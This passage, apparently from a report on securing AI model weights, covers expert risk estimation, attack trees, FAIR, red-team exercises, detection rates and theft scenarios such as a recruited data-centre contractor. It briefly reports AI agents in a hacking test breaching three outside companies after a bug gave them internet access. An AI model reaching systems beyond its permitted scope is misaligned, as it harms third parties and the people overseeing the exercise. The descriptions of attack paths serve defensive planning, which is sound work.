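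Careful wording can reduce the problem. If the question asks about published cases, the officer can set secret knowledge aside and give a wide range. The test would then measure whether the officer is honest about uncertainty, a skill that may carry over to questions about secret operations. But a wide range also lowers the information score, so the analyst would still have an advantage. A fairer test would include classified cases, but only a government could run it.

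The researchers' check on whether outlying experts gave wide ranges has a similar weakness. An expert who has watched a method work may be rightly confident in an estimate far from the group's average, but the check would classify that expert as overconfident.

### Why the method of averaging matters

Even if planners weight the experts equally, they have to choose how to combine the estimates. If one expert puts the chance that a route works at 2% and another puts it at 40%, the ordinary average is 21%.

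The alternative is to average odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds range from zero to infinity, so a geometric mean suits them. For two odds, this is the square root of their product.

- For 2%, the odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204.
- For 40%, they are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667.
- The geometric mean is √(0.0204 × 0.667) = 0.117.
- Converted back, the probability is 0.117/1.117 = 10.4%.

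On RAND's scale, 21% scores 2 and 10.4% scores 1, so the choice of formula alone could decide whether a route counts as feasible. If a successful attempt would cost the company $20 million, the expected loss from one attempt is $4.2 million by the first formula and $2.1 million by the second.

The ordinary average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the planner has no idea which. The true figure then has a 50% chance of being 2% and a 50% chance of being 40%, which gives an overall probability of 21%. The geometric mean is more suitable if both experts are roughly estimating from the same evidence, with errors that are about as likely to double the odds as to halve them.

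An expert who is sure that an attack can't work also affects the two methods differently. If the first expert says 0.02% instead of 2%, the ordinary average falls only from 21% to 20%. The geometric mean of the odds drops from 10.4% to 1.1%, and an answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero whatever anyone else said. This is dangerous when attack techniques are secret. In 1980, most academic cryptographers could have sincerely called an attack like differential cryptanalysis impossible, though the NSA already knew about it. For routes that only states are likely to use, the ordinary average is the safer default, and planners should publish the individual estimates so that others can see the disagreement.

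### Experts who cannot give their reasons

The expert who says 40% may know about a real operation but be forbidden to mention it. In that case neither average is right, because the other expert lacks the most important evidence. Delphi and IDEA depend on experts exchanging reasons, but someone with classified knowledge can offer only a number. Unable to judge the hidden evidence, the rest of the panel may defer to this person because of their job title or ignore the number because it comes with no argument.

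How far the panel should move its estimate also depends on where the secret knowledge came from. Suppose that public evidence suggests a 10% chance that a route works. Two officials with access to classified information start from that figure, and each says 40%. If both attended the same briefing, they share one piece of secret evidence, and the panel should settle on 40% if it trusts the briefing. If they learned of unrelated operations, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 6. Together they multiply the odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Either way of averaging would give 40% in both cases.

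Organisers can ask officials about secret evidence without asking them to reveal it. They might ask whether the officials saw the evidence themselves, how many separate operations it covers, how recent it is, and whether anyone else on the panel relies on the same reports. Some officials could not answer even these questions.

A government could also run its own panel of people with access to classified information and publish only the range of their estimates. Developers would still have to trust the agency that chose the panel, and an agency that uses a method has a reason to let others think it doesn't work. Nevo says the NSA apparently persuaded IBM to keep differential cryptanalysis secret.

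## Ranking the routes when some probabilities are unknown

Experts usually estimate the probability of one step of an attack at a time, but a thief has to complete a sequence of steps and may have several sequences to choose from. A developer that can't afford every defence at once has to combine these estimates to decide what to buy first. Some of the estimates, particularly those for insiders and states, could be several times too low.

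### Combining steps into paths

The usual tool is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Schneier calls these alternatives OR nodes. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief must both eavesdrop on the owner and get the owner to say it.

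The planner gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node gets the sum of its steps' costs and an OR node gets the cost of its cheapest branch. If they are probabilities, the planner multiplies the chances of success for steps that must all succeed. For alternatives that the attacker can try one after another, the planner multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

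As an invented example, take a developer with three paths to its weights and an attacker who will try them all:

- Path A is a chain of three software flaws. The steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the path succeeds 10% of the time.
- Path B is a recruited insider, with a 5% chance.
- Path C is a burglary, with a 2% chance.

The probability that all three routes fail is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 83.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 16.2%. If the developer can halve the chance of success on only one route, halving A's lowers the total by 4.7 percentage points and halving B's lowers it by 2.2, so A ranks first on these figures.

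A developer needs a separate set of figures for each class of attacker it plans for. Schneier points out that someone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, while someone worried about organised crime has to consider attackers who are willing to go to jail.

Large attack trees need more estimates than anyone can supply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* rejects full attack trees partly for this reason and partly because data are sparse for any specific network. It collects estimates for at most 14 broad stages of an attack instead. It also objects that one network cannot represent thousands of different victims, but this matters less to a developer modelling its own network.

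### Where independence fails

Multiplying 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 gives the right answer only if each figure describes attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Averages over all attackers can be badly misleading because those who get through the first step tend to be more skilled. Suppose half the attackers are experts, with chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 at the three steps, and half are beginners, with chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. But the experts complete the path 44.8% of the time and the beginners 0.4% of the time, so the true average is 22.6%, more than twice the 10% the planner would calculate.

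Paths can also share a step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, explain that calculating probabilities from the bottom of the tree upwards is unreliable when two branches contain the same step. For example, suppose thieves on paths A and B must both move the file out of the developer's network, which works half the time. If the chance of reaching the file is 20% by path A and, independently, 10% by path B, the chance of reaching it by at least one path is 28%. Halving that gives a 14.0% chance of theft, whereas treating the shared step as a separate step on each path gives 14.5%.

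That error is small, but the shared step matters a good deal for the ranking. Halving the chance of getting the file out lowers the total risk by 6.9 points, more than halving the chance of either path would. If the insider path were 30%, the reduction would be 16.7 points, again the largest available. An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, by the economist Charles Manski (2026), reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. A developer should therefore look for shared steps before arguing about which path is more dangerous. RAND's recommendations against states include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, which would protect such a step.

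### When the insider figure may be wrong

If the three paths share nothing, the choice between A and B depends on how much the developer trusts its 5% estimate for insiders. That figure might come from public cases, which leave out insiders whom nobody caught. Suppose the true figure, counting those insiders, could be 30%.

| | If B is 5% | If B is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some path succeeds | 16.2% | 38.3% |
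| Gain from halving A | 4.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Gain from halving B | 2.2 points | 13.2 points |
| Better choice | A | B |
| Cost of choosing wrongly | 2.5 points | 9.8 points |

The last row gives what decision theorists call regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available. Under the minimax regret rule, the developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) credits the rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. The largest possible regret is 9.8 points for halving A and 2.5 points for halving B, so a developer following the rule would halve B.

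Minimax regret does not account for how likely the 30% figure is. A planner who thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being right should be indifferent between the two options, because the average for B is then 10%, the same as for A. Below one in five, A is better on average, but the rule would still lead to B even if the chance were one in a thousand. It is meant for planners who cannot credibly give any probability, and for them the upper figure can determine the choice. In this example, any upper figure above 15% leads to B, so someone who wants money for insider defences only has to get 16% accepted as possible. Manski says that the possibilities should come from plausible theory and available data. The rule also does not cover routes that the planner has not listed, and in this simple form it assumes that both defences cost the same.

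A more technical objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose a vendor offers a monitoring product that would gain 13 points if B is 5%, but only 1 point if B is 30%, because insiders could then switch it off. The largest regret is now 9.8 points for halving A, 10.8 for halving B and 12.2 for the product. The rule switches from halving B to halving A, although the developer has learned nothing new about either. Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), which replies that this kind of consistency is not a virtue in itself, and that when the rule has a single winner, no other option dominates it. That is a fair defence of the choice, but a planner should still check whether an unrealistic proposal on the list is affecting the result.

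Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. If the upper figure for B were 12% instead of 30%, maximin would still mean halving B, because the worst-case risk would be 17.1%, compared with 18.1% if A were halved. Minimax regret would mean halving A, since wrongly choosing A would add 1 percentage point to the risk, while wrongly choosing B would add 2.5.

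A developer that can divide its effort need not choose one path. Manski gives a formula for splitting a population between two treatments to minimise the largest regret. With the original figures, the formula assigns 9.8/(9.8 + 2.5), or about 80%, of the effort to path B and the rest to path A, which reduces the largest regret to about 2 points. This works for defences that help in proportion to the money spent, such as checking more of the access logs, but not for defences that give no protection until they are complete, such as a vault door.

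### Expected losses and the FAIR model

None of these calculations shows whether either defence is worth its price. To estimate that, many companies use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) calls one of the most established quantitative frameworks for cyber risk. FAIR multiplies together the number of attempts a year, the share of attempts that cause a loss, and the size of the loss.

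Suppose the developer expects one serious operation every two years and would lose $20 million if its weights were stolen. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 16.2% × $20 million, or about $1.6 million a year. Halving A saves about $466,000 a year, and halving B saves about $221,000. If B is really 30%, halving A saves $343,000 a year and halving B saves $1.3 million.

The frequency of attack multiplies both savings equally, so it doesn't change which path comes first, only whether the developer should buy anything. With one operation every 20 years, halving A would save only $47,000 a year. The developer would need frequencies to rank the paths if attackers tried them at different rates, for instance if software attacks came every month and recruiters once a decade.

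FAIR analysts usually enter ranges instead of single figures. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly losses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) did this with 10,000 runs for the 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The average loss was $92.6 million, and 5% of the runs exceeded $122 million. That simulation started from a known attack, but a developer modelling the secret theft of its weights has no known attack to start from.

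Its ranges also used the common PERT distribution, whose average is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. A planner who gives path B a lowest value of 2%, a most likely value of 5% and a highest value of 30% gets an average of 8.7%. That is below path A's 10%, so the expected-loss method ranks A first, whereas minimax regret chose B. Raising the highest value to 40% takes the average to 10.3% and reverses the order. The simulation can therefore look thorough even though its answer depends on the highest value, for which the planner has the least evidence. The size of the loss raises a similar problem. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) warns that the log-normal distribution, another popular choice, understates the most extreme cyber losses.

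*Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) criticises FAIR for counting only what analysts can express in money. For model weights, whose money they count matters even more. In *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2*, Linford (2020) explains that an analysis takes the point of view of a "primary stakeholder", normally the company. Harm to other people counts when their reactions cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or fines. A regulator could use the same method with the public as the primary stakeholder, and would probably reach a very different budget.

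### RAND's threshold rule

RAND uses feasibility scores instead of frequencies or money. It assigns a defence against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at level 3. Getting an agent hired reaches that threshold at OC4 and a military takeover at OC5, so defences against them start at levels 4 and 5 respectively. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely feasible only for the two classes of state operation.

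This makes the rule usable where FAIR is hard to apply. RAND found that experts disagreed even more about how often attackers use each vector than about whether it works. However, the rule discards most of the information in the scores. It treats a vector with a 21% chance of success the same as one with a 79% chance, while one with a 19% chance falls below the line. If path B were a single vector, it would score 1 at 5% and 2 at 30%, and of these two cases the rule would require a defence against that class of attacker only at 30%. For vectors above the line, the rule also doesn't set the order in which to buy defences within a level.

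Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence, and it looked for compromises where experts disagreed. The rule therefore roughly explains why a defence is at a given level, but nobody could reconstruct the levels from the scores alone.

| Method | Attack frequencies | Chances of success | Harm in money | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
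| Attack tree | Not needed | One for each step | Not needed | Which path is most likely to work |
| Minimax regret | Needed only if they differ between paths | A range is enough | Needed only if it differs between paths | Which choice risks the smallest mistake |
| FAIR | Needed | Needed | Needed | Whether a defence is worth its price |
| RAND's threshold | Not needed | Above or below 20% | Not needed | Which security level should include a defence |

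### What an attack costs someone who already has the tools

A planner who ranks attacks by cost instead of probability has to account for states that reuse tools they already own. In RAND's example, an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit pays only the marginal cost of using it again.

The marginal cost includes the risk of losing the tool, since a defender who notices the attack may get the flaw fixed. Suppose each use costs $20,000 in wages and has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. The state's expected cost is $20,000 plus 5% of $500,000, or $45,000. A planner who ruled out every attack above $100,000 would wrongly exclude this one. The calculation also gives the developer a reason to invest in detection even when it comes too late to stop a theft. If better monitoring raised the chance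 of exposure to 50%, the state's expected cost would rise to $270,000.

### Attackers who change route

The 16.2% total assumed that the attacker would try all three paths. Many attackers can try only one, perhaps because a failure would alert the developer. An attacker who knows the odds will choose path A and succeed 10% of the time. If the developer cuts path A to 1%, the attacker can switch to the insider, so the risk falls only to 5%. A planner who assumes that the attacker will stay on path A will wrongly report a risk of 1%. Money spent on pushing path A below 5% doesn't reduce the risk unless the insider path is also cut below 5%.

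Schneier's example of a safe shows the same effect using costs. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because thieves can hire thugs to make threats instead. Schneier compares strengthening one defence far beyond the others to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

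Not every attacker has the resources to switch paths. A lone hacker who fails on path A may have no way to recruit an employee, in which case closing path A removes the hacker's chance. An intelligence service has both programmers and recruiters, so it can switch. Ignoring switching is therefore most serious for such attackers, about whom the developer has the least data. Past frequencies won't correct the mistake, because they describe what attackers did before the defences changed.

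Attackers also learn from their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that the failure of someone's first 100 attempts informs the 101st, so treating attempts as independent understates the risk. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of at least one success. If the attacker's chance rises by one percentage point after every failure, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

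### Whether the numbers are worth having

A sceptic could reasonably object that 16.2% is too precise a figure to derive from guesses. If the estimates for path A's three steps are all off by 0.1 in the same direction, the path's chance of success could be as low as 4.8% or as high as 18%. *The Role of Risk Modeling* warns of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight when they look precise. Manski calls the general problem "incredible certitude" and blames incentives, since the public and the scientific community reward strong conclusions more than honest ranges.

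Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesses, though. Many companies sort risks into low, medium and high on a coloured grid, which Huwyler says has produced arbitrary and inconsistent results. If "low" meant anything under 20%, paths A, B and C would all get the same colour, and whoever chose between them would be using private estimates that nobody could question. If the probabilities are written down, a colleague can say that 0.4 is too high for the second flaw, or that the calculation has left out a shared step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* published its estimates partly so that experts could find exactly where they disagreed.

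The estimates also don't have to be as precise as the sceptic fears. Linford calls an estimate "usefully precise" if more precision would not change the decision. If a developer can halve either path's chance of success for the same money, it only has to know which path is more likely to succeed. If path A, the chain of software flaws, has a 10% chance, the decision is the same whether the insider's chance is 12% or 30%. The security team could advise its board to fix the software flaws first unless an insider is more likely to succeed than the chain of flaws. A board member can challenge that advice more easily than a total of 16.2%, and experts on insiders can judge which path is more likely to succeed without agreeing on a figure.

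## What red teams can and cannot measure

A developer that doubts its experts' estimates can hire a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses. Staged attacks are one of the few ways a developer that has never knowingly lost its weights can get evidence about its defences. But a red team has to obey the law, stay within a budget and finish by an agreed date, so it is a poor stand-in for a foreign intelligence service.

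### How an exercise works

A developer can test whether an outsider could steal its best model by putting a dummy file of the same size on the same servers, behind the same protections, and asking the red team to move it to a machine outside the network. Letting the team take the real weights would create a new copy for someone else to steal. The dummy has to be full-sized because getting terabytes out unnoticed may be the hardest step.

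A red team that starts with no access may spend most of its time getting in. The developer can shorten the exercise by giving the team an ordinary researcher's laptop and account, an approach testers call an assumed breach. The result is then the probability of reaching the weights file given that access. If teams with such an account reach the file 60% of the time, and 30% of outside attackers could get one, then 18% of outside attackers could reach the file, provided that those who get an account are about as skilled as the testers.

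A red team's rules list the systems it must leave alone and the people to call if something breaks. Written rules may not be enough when the team uses AI agents. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) describes a hacking test that the Israeli start-up Irregular ran on Google's Gemini. A bug gave the agents internet access, and they got into the systems of three outside companies. Google said the agents had mistaken these systems for part of the test and stopped once they realised their error.

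Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so that the security staff behave normally. Those managers need a way to check whether a suspicious event is part of the exercise, or staff may dismiss a real intruder as the red team. The testers log the time of every action, and the developer later compares this log with its own alerts and messages. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as catching the team, and should separately count alarms that go off after the file has left, since those would not have saved the weights.

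### Tests that answer other questions

Companies also run several other tests that people easily confuse with red-team exercises.

| Test | Task | Do security staff know? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | Reach a set goal by any permitted route | Usually not | Whether a complete path exists and whether anyone notices |
| Penetration test | Find flaws in an agreed set of systems | Usually | A list of flaws to fix |
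| Bug bounty | Report a flaw for a reward | They know the programme exists | A stream of individual flaws |
| Test of a model's behaviour | Get the model to give harmful answers | It makes no difference | Weaknesses in the model's training or filters |

AI companies often call the last of these red teaming too. A developer can therefore truthfully report months of red teaming on a new model even if nobody has tried to steal its weights.

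Bug bounties are open to far more people than a hired team could include. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Clear reports earn more, partly because a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug helps engineers fix it. Researchers have less reason to spend months combining minor flaws into a path to the weights, or to test how long they could stay in the system unnoticed.

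OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint to search the company's own systems, which involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. A search on that scale can find many flaws, but it provides little evidence of how well defenders detect intrusions, because the defenders are taking part in it.

### What one success proves

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as evidence of how vulnerable leading AI developers are. According to Hacktron's account, quoted by Slashdot, the researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and could use them to get into OpenAI's internal code repositories. They thought they might also have been able to read email and Slack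 messages, since employees can connect those services to their ChatGPT accounts.

To prove that they had access without learning anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's coding assistant to submit a proposed change to OpenAI's main internal repository, and went no further. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they then told the company about the flaws. They describe access to accounts and code, not to model weights. A team with permission to continue could have tested whether an intruder could get from there to the weights.

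Even so, one successful intrusion is stronger evidence than any number of expert opinions. It shows that a path from outside to OpenAI's internal code existed that month and that three people with an AI model could find it, whereas RAND's OC3 class assumes ten experienced professionals. But the case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because researchers seldom write about the companies they failed to get into. The finding also went out of date quickly, since Hacktron says the route had closed by the time it published.

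### How often staged intrusions are noticed

To estimate a detection rate, the developer has to repeat the exercise and count the failures too. If its staff catch 3 of 10 staged intrusions, the best estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, so they might miss nearly every intruder or catch most of them. If they caught 30 of 100, the interval would be about 21% to 40%, but few companies could afford 100 full exercises. Shorter tests of single steps, such as whether anyone notices a large transfer, are cheaper to repeat.

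Suppose one of the three catches came only after the dummy file had left. The rate of catching the theft in time to stop it is then 2 in 10, with an interval of about 3% to 56%.

A run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. Ten failures in a row leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate, by the same reasoning that applies to years without a known theft. RAND would give a route with that success rate a score of 2, which is high enough to call for a defence. The upper bound falls below RAND's 20% threshold only after 14 failures in a row. These bounds also assume that the attempts are independent, but ten attempts by the same people with the same tools may all fail for the same reason.

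The detection rate is worth measuring despite these wide intervals, because a red team knows about every intrusion it made, unlike the people who compile dwell times. The rate also gives the developer some evidence about q, the chance that a theft becomes public.

### Five months inside a US agency

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs long exercises called SILENTSHIELD, in which its red team imitates a state's hackers without warning the target's defenders. By law, CISA can test federal agencies without their advance permission. A private company has to request a test, as the critical infrastructure organisation in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) did.

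In early 2023 CISA began a SILENTSHIELD exercise against a large, unnamed civilian agency. The team got into one part of the network through a server left unpatched against a known flaw, and into another through a phishing email to an employee. It eventually controlled the agency's whole Windows network and moved on to a partner organisation. After five months the agency's security centre still did not appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the intrusion and spent another three months helping it improve.

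Five months is a minimum, because CISA ended the test itself. The agency being tested also had advantages that it might not have against a real state. The red team left the system logs in place and, after meeting its first goals, imitated less skilled attackers to draw attention.

Whether the agency "detected" the team depends partly on what counts as detection. Security software blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. Some system administrators spent weeks looking into odd network traffic, but the security centre never heard about it. The red team watched them search and moved its tools. CISA had told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. A developer that counted automatic alerts would report a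 much better detection rate than one that counted intrusions its staff understood and stopped.

A bug in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 125 afternoons, which is less than the five months the team had. The agency might have noticed repeated transfers, and a developer can watch the few machines that hold its weights more closely than an agency can watch its whole network. A planner who relies on file size for protection should still test whether anyone would detect a slow transfer.

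The exercise tested only one agency, so it gives no detection rate for other organisations. The team also relied mainly on publicly known techniques. These were enough to expose ordinary weaknesses, so the team did not need to test whether the agency could withstand methods that only states have.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A developer can estimate how many flaws a red team missed by having a second team search separately and seeing what share of its findings the first team also found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They tag some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags.

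Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all the flaws, its 15 are a quarter of the total, so the total would be 60. The teams found 30 different flaws, so another 30 would remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap.

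| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 7 | 28 | 43 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

With 60 flaws in total, an overlap of 3 or 7 could easily happen by chance. An overlap of 10 would be more surprising for independent teams, but quite likely for teams that learned from the same courses and use the same software, because they would look in the same places. The developer would then conclude that only 5 flaws remained, when the true number was 35. Even independent teams can make the estimate too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones.

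AI models may make this worse. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was bringing in an outside firm, Cathedral, for its next security sprint because the firm had different expertise and approaches. But Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's own teams do, so both may miss flaws those models tend to miss. Hacktron used a competitor's model, which probably made its search more independent.

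According to CISA, the agency's defenders in the SILENTSHIELD exercise were used to catching internal red teams with particular habits, and a team with different habits got past nearly all their detection methods. A high detection rate against a familiar team may mostly show that the defenders have learned that team's habits.

The method also requires that neither team see the other's list and that the developer leave the first team's flaws open until the second has finished. The developer may reasonably refuse to leave a serious flaw open, in which case both teams should work at the same time. Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. If the teams divide the systems between them to save effort, the overlap will shrink and the estimate will be too high.

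### Intelligence-led tests in banking

Banks have a longer record of realistic testing. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists study which groups are likely to attack a particular bank and how those groups work. A red team then uses those groups' methods against the bank's live systems, while only the supervising authority and a small control group inside the bank know about the test. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to run such tests at least every three years.

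Red teams have less time than a patient attacker, so TIBER-EU allows the control group to give a stuck team the access that such an attacker might eventually have gained, and the test continues from there. An AI developer could imitate a zero-day in the same way, by giving the team control of one server, as if an unknown flaw had let it in, and seeing whether the remaining defences hold. The developer would not need a real zero-day, but someone would still have to estimate how likely an attacker is to have one.

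Basing a test on threat intelligence makes it more realistic for known attackers, but leaves it with the same gaps as the public record, because specialists can only describe groups that someone has observed. A developer that passes learns nothing about methods that nobody has discovered.

### Routes that testers cannot take

Testers may pose as cleaners in the developer's own offices if the developer agrees. They cannot lawfully threaten an employee's family, break into an employee's home, or pay a real bribe in secret to see who accepts. The developer can ask a volunteer to play the corrupt insider, which shows what such a person could steal, but it needs other evidence to estimate the chance that a real employee would agree. These limits matter most in RAND's categories for physical access and human intelligence, which contain 12 of its 38 attack vectors.

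A developer also can't authorise an attack on another company. CISA notes that tests rarely cover paths between organisations, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor and a vendor, a path that a red team confined to Anthropic's own systems would probably have missed.

Most red teams are tiny compared with a state's hacking operation. Five testers working for twelve weeks provide 60 person-weeks, while an operation in RAND's OC4 category, with 100 people working for a year, has 5,200. If the small team succeeds, the larger one almost certainly could too, but a failure gives the developer some evidence about attackers of roughly the same size and very little about states.

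Outsiders rarely see red-team results. Banks share theirs with regulators, and the Bank of England publishes only anonymised summaries of common weaknesses. CISA released its account in coordination with the agency it had tested, and Hacktron published its own success. Cases like these are more dramatic than a typical exercise, so they are a poor guide to how secure AI developers are in general. A developer could publish how many staged intrusions it ran, what access the teams started with, and how many its staff stopped before the team got the dummy file out, without revealing which flaws an attacker should look for.

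## Working through scenarios of theft

Scenario analysis lets a developer work through, on paper, thefts that a red team cannot lawfully stage, such as one in which a recruited data-centre technician might go undetected for two years. The developer assumes that the weights have been stolen and works out what must have happened beforehand. This can reveal assumptions that a threat model depends on but doesn't list.

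### Starting from the loss

The method comes partly from intelligence work. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, calls it "thinking backwards". The analyst assumes that an unexpected event has happened, then works out what must have been in place six months or a year earlier, and so on back to the present. Heuer finds it particularly helpful for unlikely events with very serious consequences.

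A developer can do this in four steps:

1. Assume that a particular attacker has a working copy of the weights.
2. Work backwards to the conditions that allowed it, such as who could reach the file and where the copies were.
3. For each defence the thief got past, write down the assumption it relied on.
4. List the signs the theft would have left, and who could have seen them.

The list of signs should also state which assumption each sign would overturn, because people are good at explaining signs away. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which defenders kept their strategic assumptions whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted them.

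A premortem is a group version of this. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a leader telling a project team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been listed. Telling people that the failure has already happened makes it easier to raise something awkward, such as the fact that the chief executive's account can read the weights and nobody has dared to remove the access.

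In a tabletop exercise, an organiser reveals an invented incident in stages, and people talk through their response without touching any real system. Heuer says a useful game can take a single day and start with one invented intelligence report. Someone should play the thieves, because planners tend to assume that the other side thinks as they do. In 1977, for example, many US intelligence analysts dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they reasoned that South Africa had no enemy it could usefully bomb.

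### A contractor at the data centre

Suppose a developer keeps its best model in a rented data centre. A foreign intelligence service recruits a technician at the company that maintains the machines. The technician helps the service obtain a copy of the weights and later moves to another job. Two years after the theft, an allied country's intelligence service warns the developer's government that the foreign state has the model, but refuses to say how it knows.

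| Assumption | What happened instead | Sign that someone could have seen | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff can reach the weights | The technician worked for a supplier | Maintenance that no repair request explains | Count contractors as insiders and require two people for work on these machines |
| A large transfer would set off an alarm | The copy did not cross the network that the developer monitors | Storage equipment that doesn't match the inventory | Track equipment as carefully as network traffic |
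| Investigators could reconstruct a theft | The developer had deleted its access records after a year | None by the time of the warning | Keep those records for well over two years |
| The developer would be the first to know | An ally found out by spying on the thieves | The warning itself | Agree in advance who can receive a classified warning |

Physical login keys and a bug bounty would have made no difference to this theft, though there may be other reasons to pay for them.

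The day of the warning makes a good tabletop exercise. Suppose the ally doesn't know which model the foreign state has, and the developer has since trained three more in the same building. The developer has to treat all four as possibly stolen. The maintenance company may still employ someone who works for the thieves, but confronting it could expose the ally's source. The chief executive has to decide whether to move the next training run because of evidence that nobody in the room is allowed to see. If the developer has signed the EU code of practice, its lawyer has to work out whether a secret warning starts the five-day reporting deadline.

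The organiser can then change one detail at a time to see which decisions depend on it. If the warning comes after two weeks, the access records still exist and the technician is still at work, so the developer needs a way to investigate without alerting a suspect. If the thief is one of the developer's own engineers, the two-person rule has to cover staff as well.

### How real cases compare

Three espionage cases show how realistic the long delay and the outside warning are.

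| Case | Act | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs | Passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945 | 1949, through decrypted Soviet cables | Arrest in February 1950; the decrypts in 1995 |
| SolarWinds | Intruders inside by January 2019; hidden code in its product from February 2020 | November 2020, by a customer | December 2020 |
| Microsoft signing key | Date of theft unknown; in use by May 2023 | June 2023, by a customer | July 2023 |

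The case of Fuchs, a physicist on the US wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, matches the warning most closely. American codebreakers began working on Soviet cables in 1943, in a project later named VENONA. By 1949 the decrypts pointed to Fuchs, then at Britain's nuclear research centre. British officials could not use the decrypts in court without revealing that the codebreakers had succeeded, so they needed a confession.

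Years later, the codebreakers could read messages from 1944 only because someone had kept copies. Access records are worth keeping for the same reason. Even with copies, the codebreakers read only about half of the Soviet intelligence cables sent between New York and Moscow in 1944, and fewer than one in fifty from 1945. How much they learned about a spy therefore depended partly on the year the spy's handlers sent their reports.

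Secrecy also kept the public count of spies too low. In 1990 Fuchs and David Greenglass were the only two Soviet spies the public knew of at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The release of VENONA exposed a third, Theodore Hall, whom the US government had identified by about 1950 but never prosecuted. Historians named a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. So in 1990, 45 years after the thefts, the public knew of at most half the spies.

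The Fuchs case is less like the way someone would steal weights. A physicist could carry much of a bomb's design in memory. RAND says a person could do the same with a model's architecture, but the weights are far too large to memorise. The Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until August 1949. A state with enough chips could use stolen weights almost at once, so a two-year delay in discovery would do more harm.

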